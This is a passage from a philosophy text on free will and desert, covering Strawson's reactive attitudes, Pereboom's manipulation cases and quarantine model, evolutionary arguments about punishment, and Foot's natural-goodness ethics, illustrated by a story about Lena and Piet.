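When Lena complains that Piet ought to have stayed, she is angry and may want to see him suffer. Pereboom would accept her protest if it might do some good. P. F. Strawson thought that anger like hers needs neither good effects nor libertarian free will to justify it.

### Strawson on resentment

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) tried to reconcile two groups, which he called optimists and pessimists. Optimists say that determinism does not threaten blame and punishment, because both are useful for controlling behaviour. Pessimists reply that an offender must really deserve his punishment, which requires a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson thought that the optimists had left out something vital, and that the pessimists had tried to put it back with "the obscure and panicky metaphysics of libertarianism".

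Strawson begins with ordinary feelings. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to other people's good will, ill will or indifference. When Lena's neighbours are angry on her behalf, they feel what he calls the vicarious form of resentment, and when Piet feels guilty, he is holding himself to the same demand for good will. Strawson thinks these feelings go together, and he doubts that anyone could resent every injury to himself and feel nothing about injuries to others.

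People give up resentment for two kinds of reasons, some about the injury and others about the person who caused it. If Piet left because somebody pushed him, or because he heard a child screaming, he never showed Lena the indifference she suspected, and she can go on demanding good will from him. If Piet were four years old, or deluded, she would stop demanding it and take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, seeing him as somebody to manage, train, cure or avoid. She could still pity him, and in some ways love him, but she could not really quarrel or reason with him.

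Determinism does not imply that either sort of reason applies to everybody, since it does not mean that all injuries are accidents and cannot mean that everyone is abnormal. Our reason for taking the objective attitude to a deluded man is not that his behaviour was determined, since if determinism is true, everyone's behaviour is. Strawson points out that we hold children more and more responsible as they grow up, and that it would be grotesque to think their behaviour gradually stops being determined.

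We can take the objective attitude to a normal adult for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strains of a relationship. Strawson finds it practically inconceivable that a theory such as determinism could make us take it to everyone, all the time, because ordinary human relationships consist largely of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If a determinist proposes that it would be rational to try, Strawson replies that we can criticise and adjust particular attitudes, but that the whole framework comes with human society and "neither calls for, nor permits" a justification from outside. If we could choose, we would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would have no bearing on that.

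Strawson argues strongly that determinism is not one of the excuses people already accept, but his defence of desert is weaker. He holds that willingness to let offenders suffer belongs to the same set of attitudes as resentment, and that these attitudes supply all we mean by desert. But he admits that his description probably reflects local and temporary features of his own culture. Even if people cannot live together without minding how others treat them, they may be able to live without believing that wrongdoers should suffer when it helps nobody.

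### Whether a natural practice can be unfair

Sceptics reply that a practice can be natural and still unfair. Duelling also expressed strong feelings about how gentlemen should treat one another, and we now criticise it. Strawson could answer that we criticise it by standards we already have, but fairness is one of those standards, and sceptics say that blame fails to meet it.

The sceptic can base an objection on Strawson's own list of excuses. Among the people we tend to see objectively, Strawson includes anyone "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances". Piet, who learned his greed in a famine before he was six, may be one of them. If his childhood counts in his favour because he did not choose it, the sceptic can ask why other people's unchosen childhoods do not count in theirs. Strawson can reply that the misfortune matters only when it leaves someone incapable of ordinary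 relationships, but many people feel some pull to excuse Piet even though he is capable of them.

Strawson also compares our commitment to the reactive attitudes with our commitment to induction (drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones), which nobody can justify from outside and nobody gives up. In *Taking Free Will Skepticism Seriously*, Vilhauer (2012) suggests that the two commitments are less alike than they look. He starts from the claim, accepted by all the main schools of ethics, that we have a very strong reason not to harm other people intentionally. His character Ludwig, who waves pokers at people to emphasise his points, begins to doubt induction. Ludwig can no longer rely on the belief that pokers cause injuries, so his reason not to wave them loses much of its force. Doubt about free will leaves the reason not to harm intact and weakens one of the things that might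 override it, the claim that somebody deserves to be harmed. A person can therefore act on doubts about free will without abandoning the least controversial demand of morality.

### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom's best-known argument against compatibilism uses four cases in which Professor Plum kills a man named White for personal advantage. In each case, something determines Plum's decision, and he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set for acting freely.

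| Case | What determines Plum's decision | Does anyone intend the killing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he thinks the matter over, which makes his reasoning more selfish | Yes |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to be often, but not always, selfish | Yes |
| 3 | The training practices of his community made him reason in the same way | No |
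| 4 | The past and the laws of nature, as for any ordinary person in a deterministic world | No |

Pereboom designs the case so that the button influences Plum without turning him into a puppet. Plum is often selfish even without the button, though he sometimes controls himself for moral reasons. He wants to kill White and approves of that desire, but it is not irresistible. Pereboom supposes that the decision to kill takes exactly 15 units of selfishness, the most the equipment can produce. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, the decision would have taken 16 units, and he would have let White live. His reasoning therefore responds to circumstances.

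The argument then goes as follows.

1. In Case 1, Plum does not deserve blame, in the basic desert sense.
2. No difference between Case 1 and Case 2 matters to whether he deserves blame, and the same is true of Cases 2 and 3, and of Cases 3 and 4.
3. So Plum does not deserve blame in Case 4.
4. If determinism is true, everyone who does wrong is in the same position as Plum in Case 4, and nobody deserves blame.

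Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four judgements is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did. Case 1 is meant to make this vivid, since many people are not inclined to excuse someone when they hear only that the past and the laws of nature determined his choice.

John Martin Fischer answers by separating the first case from the rest. In *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom*, he argues that responsibility requires an action to come from a reasoning process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. The process becomes his own when he sees that his choices affect the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or resent him for them, and bases both beliefs on the evidence. In Case 1 the neuroscientists replace Plum's own process with another. In Case 2 they give him his initial dispositions and then leave him alone. Nobody chooses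 his initial dispositions, and Fischer thinks responsibility depends on what a person does with the ones he has.

Pereboom replies that small outside influences affect our reasoning all the time. A bad smell can make people judge others more harshly, and someone may behave badly after hearing that his team has lost. We still regard their reasoning as their own, and the button affects Plum in much the same way. This is a fair answer to the claim about ownership, but it may weaken the first step of the argument. The more closely the button resembles a bad smell, the less obvious it is that Plum is blameless. Fischer suspects that Plum might be responsible even in Case 1, though much less to blame. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, Michael McKenna calls it ill-advised to look for a difference between the cases and instead denies outright that the manipulation removes Plum's responsibility.

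Another possibility is that people excuse Plum because they have somebody else to blame. This is probably only part of the explanation, since a brain tumour that made him more selfish that morning would also seem to count in his favour, though nobody else would be to blame. But Strawson would say that the tumour counts because it is an abnormality. Pereboom offers the four cases mainly to people who have not yet taken a side, and he does not claim that they must convince a committed compatibilist.

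### Protest in place of desert

If the sceptics are right, Lena must stop thinking that Piet deserves to suffer, but she does not have to treat him like a four-year-old. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom reject the ways of holding people responsible that look only to the past, and keep those that aim to reform wrongdoers and reconcile them with others. Pereboom describes blame as a stance of moral protest. On this view, Lena can still tell Piet that what he did was wrong and ask him to account for it.

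*The Stance of Moral Protest*, a chapter by Pereboom, adds another aim, restoring the victim's integrity. This helps when Piet is leaving the valley for good. Lena's protest can no longer improve him or mend anything between them, but by protesting in front of the neighbours she can still refuse to be someone others may abandon without a word. The chapter also distinguishes guilt from regret. Pereboom defines guilt as including the thought that one deserves its pain. Regret is a painful response to one's own wrongdoing without that thought, so a sceptic who has let a partner down can consistently feel it.

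Strawson worried that without reactive attitudes we could only manage one another. Protest differs from management because the protester gives Piet reasons and expects an answer. But Pereboom does want to eliminate resentment and indignation, which he thinks presuppose, or nearly presuppose, basic desert. Strawson would doubt that people can do this. Lena may be able to stop wishing Piet harm but not to stop feeling wronged, and it is not obvious that feeling wronged commits her to a belief about what he deserves.

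### Punishment as quarantine

Protest will not stop a violent man, and critics of free will scepticism often say that sceptics have no acceptable way of dealing with crime. Caruso's *The Public Health-Quarantine Model* addresses this complaint. A sceptic cannot accept retributivism, the view that offenders should suffer because they deserve it, and the usual alternatives have moral problems too. For example, a theory that relies only on deterrence, as Darwin's note did, might seem to allow the authorities to punish an innocent person if that frightened enough others.

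Pereboom and Caruso start instead from quarantine. A state may quarantine a woman who carries a deadly virus, even though she did nothing to deserve it, because other people have a right to defend themselves. For the same reason, it may detain a man who is likely to kill. *Retributivism, Free Will, and the Public Health-Quarantine Model* (2022) limits the state to the minimum harm required for adequate protection. Spinoza's remark about the man bitten by a mad dog already justified restraint without desert, but it did not include this limit. The limit also answers a difficulty in d'Holbach's comparison of criminals with rivers, which seemed to permit any measure that worked.

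The limit would change prisons a great deal. We do not make quarantine unpleasant on purpose, so detention would have to be as comfortable as safety allows, and it would have to end when the danger did. Caruso also wants states to prevent crime as public health services prevent disease, by addressing the social conditions in which it is common. D'Holbach had asked for much the same. In *Crime Protection and Compassion*, Pereboom (2021) combines the right of defence with limited general deterrence, within bounds taken from Kant.

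The model has two awkward consequences. It seems to imply that a man who murdered his wife forty years ago, and is now no danger to anyone, should go free as soon as the police find him, unless deterrence justifies holding him. It might also allow the detention of a man who has hurt nobody, if a reliable test showed that he soon would. Sceptics can reply that no such test exists, and that locking up people who have done nothing would frighten everybody else. But critics argue that if nobody can tell who is dangerous, the model cannot be used to decide whom to detain or when to release them. Retributivists have less trouble here because they base punishment on what the person did, though they still have to show that he deserves it.

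### Promises, consent and paternalism

Giving up desert may mean giving up more than sceptics expect. Coates argues in *Hard Incompatibilism and the Participant Attitude* that if Pereboom is right, we can no longer make sense of the obligation to keep a promise, the significance of consent, or what is wrong with interfering in people's lives for their own good. None of these requires anyone to feel resentment, so showing that we can live without resentment would not help Pereboom. In each case, a person's own choice changes what others may do to him or ask of him. For example, Piet had no duty to stand at the lower end of the valley until he said that he would.

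The four cases seem to support Coates. If neuroscientists had pressed a button that made Piet promise, his promise probably would not bind him. But if that case does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary deterministic world, ordinary promises do not bind either. Coates adds that if a sceptic finds a relevant difference, compatibilists can probably use it to block Pereboom's argument about Plum.

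Coates considers the reply that a promise might make it good to do as one said without creating a strict obligation. He thinks this may be close enough to ordinary promising, but asks why our actions could not then also make blame good or especially fitting. If they could, the sceptic's position would be very close to some forms of compatibilism.

A sceptic may do better to appeal to what promises are for. Lena went up the valley because Piet's promise led her to expect him to stay. Even if the neuroscientists made him promise, she relied on it, and her children will be just as hungry if he leaves. So even the manipulated Piet has a reason to stay, or at least to warn her. This reason depends on her needs and expectations, not on how he came to make the promise. Basic desert, by definition, cannot depend on anybody's needs, because it is supposed to hold even when blame does no good. The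 sceptic can therefore point to a difference between promising and desert that compatibilists cannot use to defend Plum's blameworthiness.

The same approach works for consent and paternalism, though less easily. A surgeon who operates on Lena without asking ignores what she wants for her own body, and her wishes matter to her whatever caused them. People also tend to know their own lives better than anyone who might interfere. But on this view, the objection to interference is weaker when others do know best. Coates could object that this leaves something out, since many people think Lena is entitled to make her own mistakes even then.

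### Why people want wrongdoers to suffer

Most people feel quite sure that some offenders deserve to suffer. Defenders of desert can treat this feeling as evidence for their view, but according to an evolutionary argument, it is not evidence.

In a large group, punishing a free rider usually leaves the punisher worse off. If Lena weighed the consequences for herself, she would let a man who took her meat go unpunished, and he would know it. But if she feels that he should suffer, even when punishing him harms her, people who know her temper will leave her meat alone, and she may do better over the years than a calmer neighbour. Natural selection could therefore have favoured the feeling because it deterred people, whether or not anyone has ever deserved anything.

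Lena normally would not have the experience of seeing a deer if there were no deer, so the experience is evidence of one. But she would feel that Piet deserves to suffer whether or not he did, so on this argument her feeling is not evidence that he does.

The explanation fits other findings. Chimpanzees take revenge on thieves. Morris also cites research by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues in which 21-month-old children rewarded and punished others according to how they had behaved, and eight-month-old babies liked those who punished bad behaviour. Morris thinks this is too early for moral instruction to be the cause. However, nobody has shown that selection favoured deterrence in particular. Even if it did, the argument would remove one reason for thinking that some people deserve to suffer, but it would not prove that nobody does.

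The argument leaves Strawson's position largely intact, because he does not treat resentment as a sign of some further fact about desert. It counts against the pessimist, who relies on an intuition that suffering fits wrongdoing, and may also count against the sceptic. If feelings of blame follow what it was once useful to deter, so may feelings of excuse, since punishing a man whom someone else controls achieves little. Our reluctance to blame Plum in Case 1 would then be no better as evidence than our wish to punish him in Case 4. The sceptic can then turn to Vilhauer's idea that anyone who wants to hurt another person needs a reason strong enough to override the reason not to. If our intuitions about desert are not evidence, desert provides no such reason. A similar argument may threaten all moral beliefs, including the belief that we should not hurt people, and that needs separate treatment.

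The wish to punish may produce belief in free will. Morris reports that in *Free to Punish* (2014), the psychologist Cory Clark and her colleagues found that people attributed more free will to someone who had acted immorally than to someone whose act was morally neutral. Clark's team concluded that people attribute free will partly to justify punishment. If so, the belief's popularity is poor evidence that it is true. The finding could have another explanation, though. Breaking a rule that most people keep usually means resisting social pressure, which could make the choice look freer even to an observer with no wish to punish.

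Azim Shariff and colleagues tried to find out whether people want to punish for the sake of desert or for some later benefit, which Clark's studies did not test. In one of their studies, people who believed more strongly in free will favoured more retributive punishment, but not more punishment meant to bring some benefit. In another, participants who had read a scientific argument against free will recommended prison sentences about half as long as those a control group chose. That is a very large effect for a short text. The later review of 145 experiments found no good evidence that such texts affect behaviour, which is a reason to be careful with this result.

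Jim Everett and colleagues began another set of studies from the observation that American conservatives believe in free will more than liberals do. They found that this was mostly because conservatives judge more things to be wrong. When an act offended liberals more than conservatives, liberals attributed more free will to the person who did it.

### Whether sceptics may keep the word "wrong"

Morris uses these studies against the sceptics. Some philosophers, such as Manuel Vargas, want to revise the idea of free will so that it no longer includes anything incompatible with determinism. Pereboom objects that this changes the subject. If we say that a murderer acted of his own free will, he argues, ordinary listeners will think the murderer deserves to suffer and will be harder to persuade otherwise. Yet Pereboom still calls acts wrong while denying that anyone deserves blame for them. He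 has compared people's moral worth to the value we might see in a car or a work of art. Morris replies that this is not what people mean by "wrong" either. He thinks the research and the evolutionary account both show that desert is central to ordinary moral judgement, so "wrong" without desert is as much a new concept as free will without it.

If sceptics then insist on ordinary meanings, they must give up "wrong" along with free will. If they allow revision, they have no good reason to reject a compatibilist like Daniel Dennett. He too rejects basic desert and justifies punishment by its future benefits, but he says that people have free will, meaning roughly that they can foresee consequences, understand norms and respond to both. Morris also doubts that sceptics can fall back on judgements about states of affairs, such as "it would be good to cure cancer". He suspects that these either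 covertly assume an obligation to look for a cure or merely report that people want one. The second claim seems wrong, because it was bad for Lena's children to go hungry, and someone who says so need not be reporting what anybody wants.

The best reply for sceptics is that removing desert from "free will" is a bigger revision than removing it from "wrong". In this debate, free will is by definition the control that basic desert requires, so without desert nothing is left of what the two sides were arguing about. "Wrong" has other content. When we call Piet's leaving wrong, we also mean that he had strong reason to stay, that he hurt people who relied on him, and that others may object. Parents tell a three-year-old that it is wrong to hit his sister, and few of them think that he deserves to suffer for it. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's happiness, have never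 believed in basic desert, yet they have called things wrong for more than two centuries and their readers have understood them. Vilhauer notes that other schools don't need retribution either. The studies do not contradict this, since they show that judging an act wrong goes together with wanting to blame somebody for it, not that blame is part of what "wrong" means.

This reply works better for desert than for obligation. If "Piet was wrong to leave" implies that he could have stayed, in a sense that determinism excludes, then a sceptic who keeps the word "wrong" is changing a more central part of its meaning. Pereboom does this, so Morris's complaint has force against that part of his view. A sceptic can avoid the complaint by accepting that a weaker sense of "can", one compatible with determinism, is enough for obligation, and denying only that it is enough for desert.

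Such a sceptic is close to Dennett in theory, since neither believes in basic desert, but they might treat offenders quite differently. In a discussion with Caruso that Morris quotes, Dennett defends a system of praise, blame, reward and punishment by its benefits, and he is willing to call it a system of desert. Pereboom and Caruso rest detention mainly on the right of defence, and allow only the minimum harm that protection requires. The two sides also disagree about whether to say that offenders had free will. Pereboom thinks that saying so encourages retribution. If Clark and her colleagues are right that the wish to punish comes first and belief in free will follows, dropping the phrase "free will" might reduce retribution less than he hopes.

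## Whether facts about a social species can justify norms

Even if Piet does not deserve to suffer, a sceptic can say that he had strong reason to stay at his post. The reason seems to come from ordinary facts. Humans live by cooperating, hunts fail when partners desert, and children go hungry when hunts fail. Piet can accept these facts and still ask why he ought to have stayed.

### Hume's gap and Moore's question

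In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume noticed that writers on morality moved without explanation from claims about what is the case to claims about what people ought to do. He asked how an "ought" claim could follow from others "entirely different from it".

Hume's point is that facts alone do not logically entail a norm. "Lena's children will go hungry if Piet leaves" does not entail that he ought to stay. The conclusion follows if we add that people ought not to desert those who rely on them, but then we need some support for that premise. Findings about cooperation therefore cannot prove a norm by themselves. They still matter, because once we accept the premise, what it requires of Piet depends on the facts. Hume's point also does not show that the premise is false, or that moral facts are something beyond facts about people. Water is H2O, even though "This glass contains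 water" does not entail by logic alone that the glass contains H2O.

G. E. Moore's open question argument, from 1903, challenges definitions of "good" as some natural property, such as doing the most for human welfare. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains it, a person who grants that an act does the most for human welfare can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can sensibly ask whether an unmarried man is a bachelor. Moore concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

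At most, Moore's argument shows that "good" does not mean the same as "doing the most for human welfare". The two could still be the same thing, just as water is H2O even though people could once sensibly ask whether it was. The argument is not quite reliable even as a test of meaning, since a correct definition may be too complicated to recognise at once. So a theory that identifies moral facts with facts about a social species can survive both Hume's and Moore's objections, but it has to give us some reason to accept the identification.

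### How a kind of creature lives

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) thought that Hume's gap looks unbridgeable only because philosophers take the facts to be free of value. She argued that we cannot even describe a living thing without a standard for how things of its kind should be. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), she said that she had turned to moral philosophy in 1945, when news of the concentration camps reached Oxford. The leading theories of the time held that moral judgements express attitudes, and she thought that if they were true, telling a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" would have no substance.

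Philippa Foot's book *Natural Goodness* (2001) builds on her student Michael Thompson's work on sentences like "Humans have 32 teeth". This sentence describes how humans are when nothing has gone wrong, so it can be true even though few adults have all 32. In Moosavi's example, from *Natural Goodness without Natural History*, "the bobcat has four legs" would be true even if most bobcats lost a leg in accidents.

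Thompson adds that such statements fit together as means and ends. The bobcat has sharp eyesight in order to hunt at dawn and dusk, and it hunts then in order to stalk its prey unseen. Moosavi points out that a means-end relation requires more than cause and effect. In the life cycle of a volcano, which forms, erupts and becomes extinct, each stage helps to cause the next, but no volcano is defective for failing to erupt. She concludes that the stages in a creature's life must also be good for it. The theory therefore treats descriptions of life as already containing values, rather than deriving values from facts that contain none.

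The description shows what a member of the species needs. A peacock needs a colourful tail to attract a mate. Foot contrasts the tail with the blue patch on a blue tit, which as far as she knew plays no part in the bird's life, so a blue tit without one is odd but not defective. Whether lacking a feature is a defect depends on the feature's usual role, not its effect on one occasion. Levy (2009) notes that a slow deer is still defective even if a swift one happens to run into a trap.

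Some needs belong to the group. Wolves hunt in packs, and Foot says there is something wrong with a wolf that eats without joining the hunt. She says the same of a honeybee that finds food and does not dance to tell the others where it is, even though neither animal necessarily suffers for its defect.

Foot thinks that we judge human character in the same way. People need to rely on each other's promises, and they need courage because they face danger and loss. The philosopher Peter Geach had said that men need virtues as bees need stings, even though a honeybee that stings a large animal dies. On this view, someone who does not treat his own promise as a reason, as Piet did not that day, has a defect of will, much as an owl that sees badly at night has a defect of sight.

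In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse says more about what a good life for a creature includes. Settegast explains in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* how Hursthouse adds to the list as she moves from plants to people.

| Kind of creature | What we evaluate | Natural ends |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Parts and processes such as growth | Survival of the individual, continuance of the species |
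| Simpler animals | These, and behaviour, emotions and desires | The same two, and characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain |
| Social animals | The same as for simpler animals | The same three, and the good functioning of the group |
| Humans | Actions done for reasons, emotions and desires | The same four as for other social animals |

According to Hursthouse, a group functions well when living in it helps its members achieve the other three ends. A trait is good if it serves all the ends, so one that helped people survive but kept them in constant pain would not be good. She doesn't consider bodily health when judging whether someone is a good human being, because we can't shape our kidneys by reasoning. Reason doesn't add a fifth end, but it lets people question any particular way of pursuing the four, which is why human lives vary much more than the lives of wolves.

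### Defects in a determined world

This kind of evaluation is compatible with determinism. An owl that cannot see at night is defective even if its eyes could not have developed in any other way, and a shallow-rooted oak is defective although it had no choice. If Foot is right, Lena can truly say that Piet's will was defective, even though the past and the laws of nature fixed his character. *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology* makes the further claim that, for moral realists of this kind, human nature and what makes human life go well settle what is right and wrong as well as what is good and bad, whatever the truth about free will.

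Showing that something is a defect does not yet show that it is wrong, so claims about right and wrong need a further argument. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, compare "Mosquitoes ought to have mouthpieces suitable for sucking blood" with the "ought" we use in deciding what to do. They connect the two through the idea of a reason. On their account, human nature determines what counts as sound practical reasoning, and a fact is a reason for an act if it would be sound reasoning to do the act because of that fact. If Piet's promise was a reason to stay, and nothing outweighed it, then he ought to have stayed.

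Determinists can accept this argument, but the kind of "ought" it supports depends on which sense of "can" obligation requires. If the weak sense is enough, Piet could have stayed, and Lena's "ought" is an ordinary moral one. If obligation requires the strong sense, we can still judge from human nature how a person with a sound will would have acted, since creatures often fall short of standards they have no power to meet. But that judgment is closer to Pereboom's "ought" of recommendation.

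Foot wanted more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she thought many natural defects are simply bad luck, but that we can attribute defects of will to a person and blame him for them. A sceptic can agree if Foot meant only that greed belongs to Piet's character in a way that a weak heart does not. But the childhood famine that made Piet greedy was also bad luck. The theory supports what Lena says about his character, and perhaps her protest, but it does not show that he deserves to suffer.

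The comparison with plants also misses part of what "wrong" means. We don't resent an oak for having bad roots, or ask it to explain them. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that Foot and her followers greatly exaggerate what our talk of good and bad plants tells us about ethics. Foot could reply that we object to people and not to oaks because people can understand an objection. This seems right, but it means that our objections are appropriate because of an ability that oaks lack.

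### Infanticide, tribes and successful free riders

When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs already there. The mothers then become fertile sooner and bear the new males' young. "Male lions kill their rivals' cubs in order to father their own" seems to describe how lions live as truly as "the bobcat hunts at dawn and dusk" describes bobcats. If such descriptions set the standard for members of a species, a male that spared the cubs would be a defective lion.

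Hursthouse can answer that a male lion who kills cubs harms the pride and does nothing for the continuance of the species, even if he increases his share of the next generation, so the killing fails to serve the four ends together. But we could not have learned from observing lions that we should count the cubs' survival and leave out the male's success as a father. We chose ends that make sense of a good life for lions in general. If biologists found that human males had a similar tendency to kill infants, we would not conclude that a man who protected another man's child had something wrong with him.

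Foot would agree, since her theory is not about what most members of a species do. She also accepts that standards depend on the kind of creature. Darwin said that if people were reared exactly like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Foot's theory seems to allow that they could be right, for their kind. Its norms would be stance-independent, because a species' needs do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they would not bind every rational creature.

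Tribalism is harder to handle, because it may serve all four ends for the people who practise it. A strong clan that raids its neighbours can eat better, raise more children, enjoy itself and hold together well, and Hursthouse's fourth end concerns the functioning of one's own group. According to Settegast, Christopher Gowans objects that the four ends do not yield the equal concern for everyone that we expect of morality. Settegast replies that Hursthouse never meant us to test moral beliefs directly against them. She thinks we improve our outlook bit by bit, using the beliefs we still trust to criticise others, as sailors might replace the planks of a ship at sea. A raider may notice that the children in the next valley feel hunger just as his own do, and find that he can't justify treating their hunger as unimportant.

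That is a good way to criticise raiding, but it relies on the badness of hunger, whoever feels it, and on the demand to treat like cases alike, and very little on how well the raider's own clan functions. Darwin also had to appeal to reason to extend sympathy beyond the tribe.

Successful free riders are a central test for the theory. Suppose that one wolf in ten regularly lives off the others' hunting, and that idling benefits a wolf as long as few others do it. It is then unclear why idling would be a defect rather than one of the ways wolves live. Drones, for example, gather no pollen, but people don't consider them defective bees. Chrisoula Andreou, quoted in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* (Hendley, 2009), similarly thinks the reasonable default view about people is that "being a mixed moral type is naturally sound".

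Foot can answer that drones serve the hive by mating, while the idle wolf adds nothing to the pack. This explains the difference if we judge a trait by what it does for the pack rather than by how well the animal with the trait does. Moosavi's work makes judging by how well the individual does look better in other cases. She argues that comparing an animal with its species leads us to misjudge individuals that have adapted in their own way, and proposes judging each animal by how it would fare under various conditions. Her account may be fairer to an unusual animal that copes well, but it seems to make an idle wolf that thrives harder to criticise.

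Even if a human free rider has a defective will, he may not care. Foot tried to show Voorhoeve that his indifference does not matter, using the example of a young man who smokes and says he does not care about getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most of us think he is being silly, whatever he wants now. If we are right, people can have reasons that do not depend on their present desires, and Foot says it is then hard to find a principle that makes prudence part of rationality but leaves out justice. A defender of the free rider would offer the principle that rationality concerns a person's own life as a whole, since the smoker will suffer for his choice and the free rider may not. Foot's example does not rule out that principle.

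### The wolf that can reason

John McDowell put the free rider's question more sharply in his 1995 essay "Two Sorts of Naturalism". He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. Until then, it joined the hunt because that is what wolves do. Now it can think of alternatives, such as lying in the shade while the others hunt and then sharing the meal, and it can ask why it should help.

We might tell a wolf that can reason that wolves need to hunt together. McDowell points out that this does not show that this particular wolf needs to. "Humans have 32 teeth" and "I am a human" do not entail that I have 32 teeth, and "Wolves need to cooperate" and "I am a wolf" likewise do not entail that I need to cooperate. Thompson's statements about a species can be true despite exceptions, so the wolf can regard itself as an exception. If we add that an idle wolf is defective, the wolf can ask why it should mind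 being defective.

McDowell thinks that reason "enables and even obliges us to step back" from our nature as a species, so nature alone can't tell a reasoning creature what to do. But he does not conclude from this that the wolf should idle. In his view, upbringing teaches people to recognise reasons, such as a friend's need, and they can test any of these only by relying on other reasons.

Hlobil and Nieswandt reply on Foot's behalf that the wolf's question is ambiguous. The wolf may want a further reason to hunt, beyond the fact that the pack relies on it. But if every reason required a further reason, nobody could have a sufficient reason for anything. Or the wolf may want evidence that the pack's reliance really is a reason. Facts about how wolves live could be part of that evidence without being the wolf's motive. Similarly, a good friend helps because her friend is in trouble, not because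 humans need friendship, and people often draw valid inferences without being able to say what makes them valid.

This reply answers one common objection, that Foot's theory would make people act out of a wish to be good specimens. It is less successful against a wolf that wants evidence. The wolf can accept every fact about the pack and still ask why the needs of wolves, rather than its own needs or those of every animal that can suffer, determine what counts as a good reason for it. Hlobil and Nieswandt say that a critic who appeals to some other standard of reasoning assumes what Foot denies. That is fair, but the critic can reply that Foot also assumes what the critic denies. The wolf can ask the same question about reasons that Moore asked about the word "good".

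Hursthouse accepts much of what McDowell says. On Settegast's reading, she treats the four ends as part of how we already understand one another's reasons, not as proof that would convince an outsider. The ends help to explain why honesty and kindness are good reasons. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that humans could ever satisfy all four at once, since evolution assembled our drives without an overall plan. Hursthouse answers that thinking about how to live would be pointless unless we assumed that people can flourish. Her answer has the same weakness as Kant's argument for freedom, because having to assume something when we deliberate does not make it true. And even if Williams was right, people could have good reason to look for the least bad way of living together.

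### Whether natural functions serve anyone's good

William FitzPatrick challenges the theory's biology. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics*, he accepts that organs and behaviour have functions, and that a heart valve that fails to perform its function is defective. He asks what makes something a function and not just a useful side effect. The noise a heart makes is useful to doctors, but the heart's function is to pump blood. The usual explanation is that hearts spread through past generations because they pumped blood.

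If that is what a function is, then every function in an animal's body and behaviour helped the genes behind it to spread more than rival genes did. This often benefits the animal, but a trait can have a function even when it spreads genes at the animal's expense. Infanticide by male lions can have a function just as the heart's pumping does. FitzPatrick concludes that natural functions do not in general serve flourishing, and so we cannot learn from them what a good human life is. He says this might have been different if a benevolent designer had made us to flourish. Millum, in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, agrees that Foot's judgements about living things require an evolutionary account of function.

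Foot had tried to avoid this by separating functions from adaptations. Hendley quotes her as saying that to call a feature an adaptation is "to place it in the history of a species", whereas to give its function is to say what part it plays in the lives of individuals now. In Woodford's (2016) similar account of the disagreement, Darwinians find purpose in natural selection, while Thompson and Foot find it in the pattern of a life cycle. People could certainly see that eyes are for seeing long before Darwin. But FitzPatrick's difficulty remains, because Foot needs a way to distinguish what a feature is for from what it merely happens to do, and she can't appeal to what is good for the animal unless she can explain why that determines the function.

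Moosavi (2019) offers such an explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. It rests on an "organizational" theory of function that focuses on the flourishing of organisms rather than the spread of their genes. But she grants that we cannot learn from biology in detail what human flourishing consists in.

Foot and her defenders appeal to practical reason. Giving and asking for reasons is part of how humans live, as hunting in packs is part of how wolves live. Other animals go for the good things they see, Foot wrote, while "human beings go for what they see as good". In her view, being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have any is not a defective choice, because human good differs from the good of plants and animals. Even if natural selection gave us a taste for revenge or for favouring our own tribe, we can ask whether these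 are good reasons for acting.

This reply answers FitzPatrick's worry about what the theory would require of us, since the spread of genes no longer sets the standard. But it also weakens human nature as a foundation for morality. If we have to know which reasons are good before we can say what it is for humans to live well, the human way of life cannot be our evidence that those reasons are good. Defenders mostly accept this. Moosavi says the theory is meant only to show that moral evaluation is of the same type as our evaluations of other living things, not to derive particular virtues from facts we could recognise without making value judgements.

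Tim Lewens argued in 2020 that Thompson's life forms are at best useful shortcuts for biologists. Other philosophers, including Jennifer Lockhart and Micah Lott in 2024, have defended them. Thompson's defenders hold that biologists must rely on judgements about life forms to recognise anything as alive, so evolutionary biology cannot refute those judgements. Eckert (2025) lists, among current objections, the charge that the theory is sliding from naturalism towards Kant, and hopes to answer these objections with recent work on purpose in biology and on causal powers. Even if biologists do need the idea of a life form, that would show only that describing living things requires some evaluation, and a person can recognise a lion as alive without approving of what lions do.

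Facts about social life can still help justify norms without an appeal to what is natural for our species. Humans are helpless for years after birth, cannot watch everyone they depend on, and suffer when others abandon them. Anyone who already thinks that human suffering matters can use these facts to show why promises should bind. The premise that suffering matters is still evaluative, but it is much less controversial than the claim that we ought to live as our species does.

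## Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Some philosophers think we don't need a separate premise that suffering matters, because moral truths are truths about how people can live and work together. In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) defend a view of this kind, in which moral facts depend on what humans are like and how we can live together, but not on what anyone thinks the moral facts are.

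### Norms that make cooperation pay

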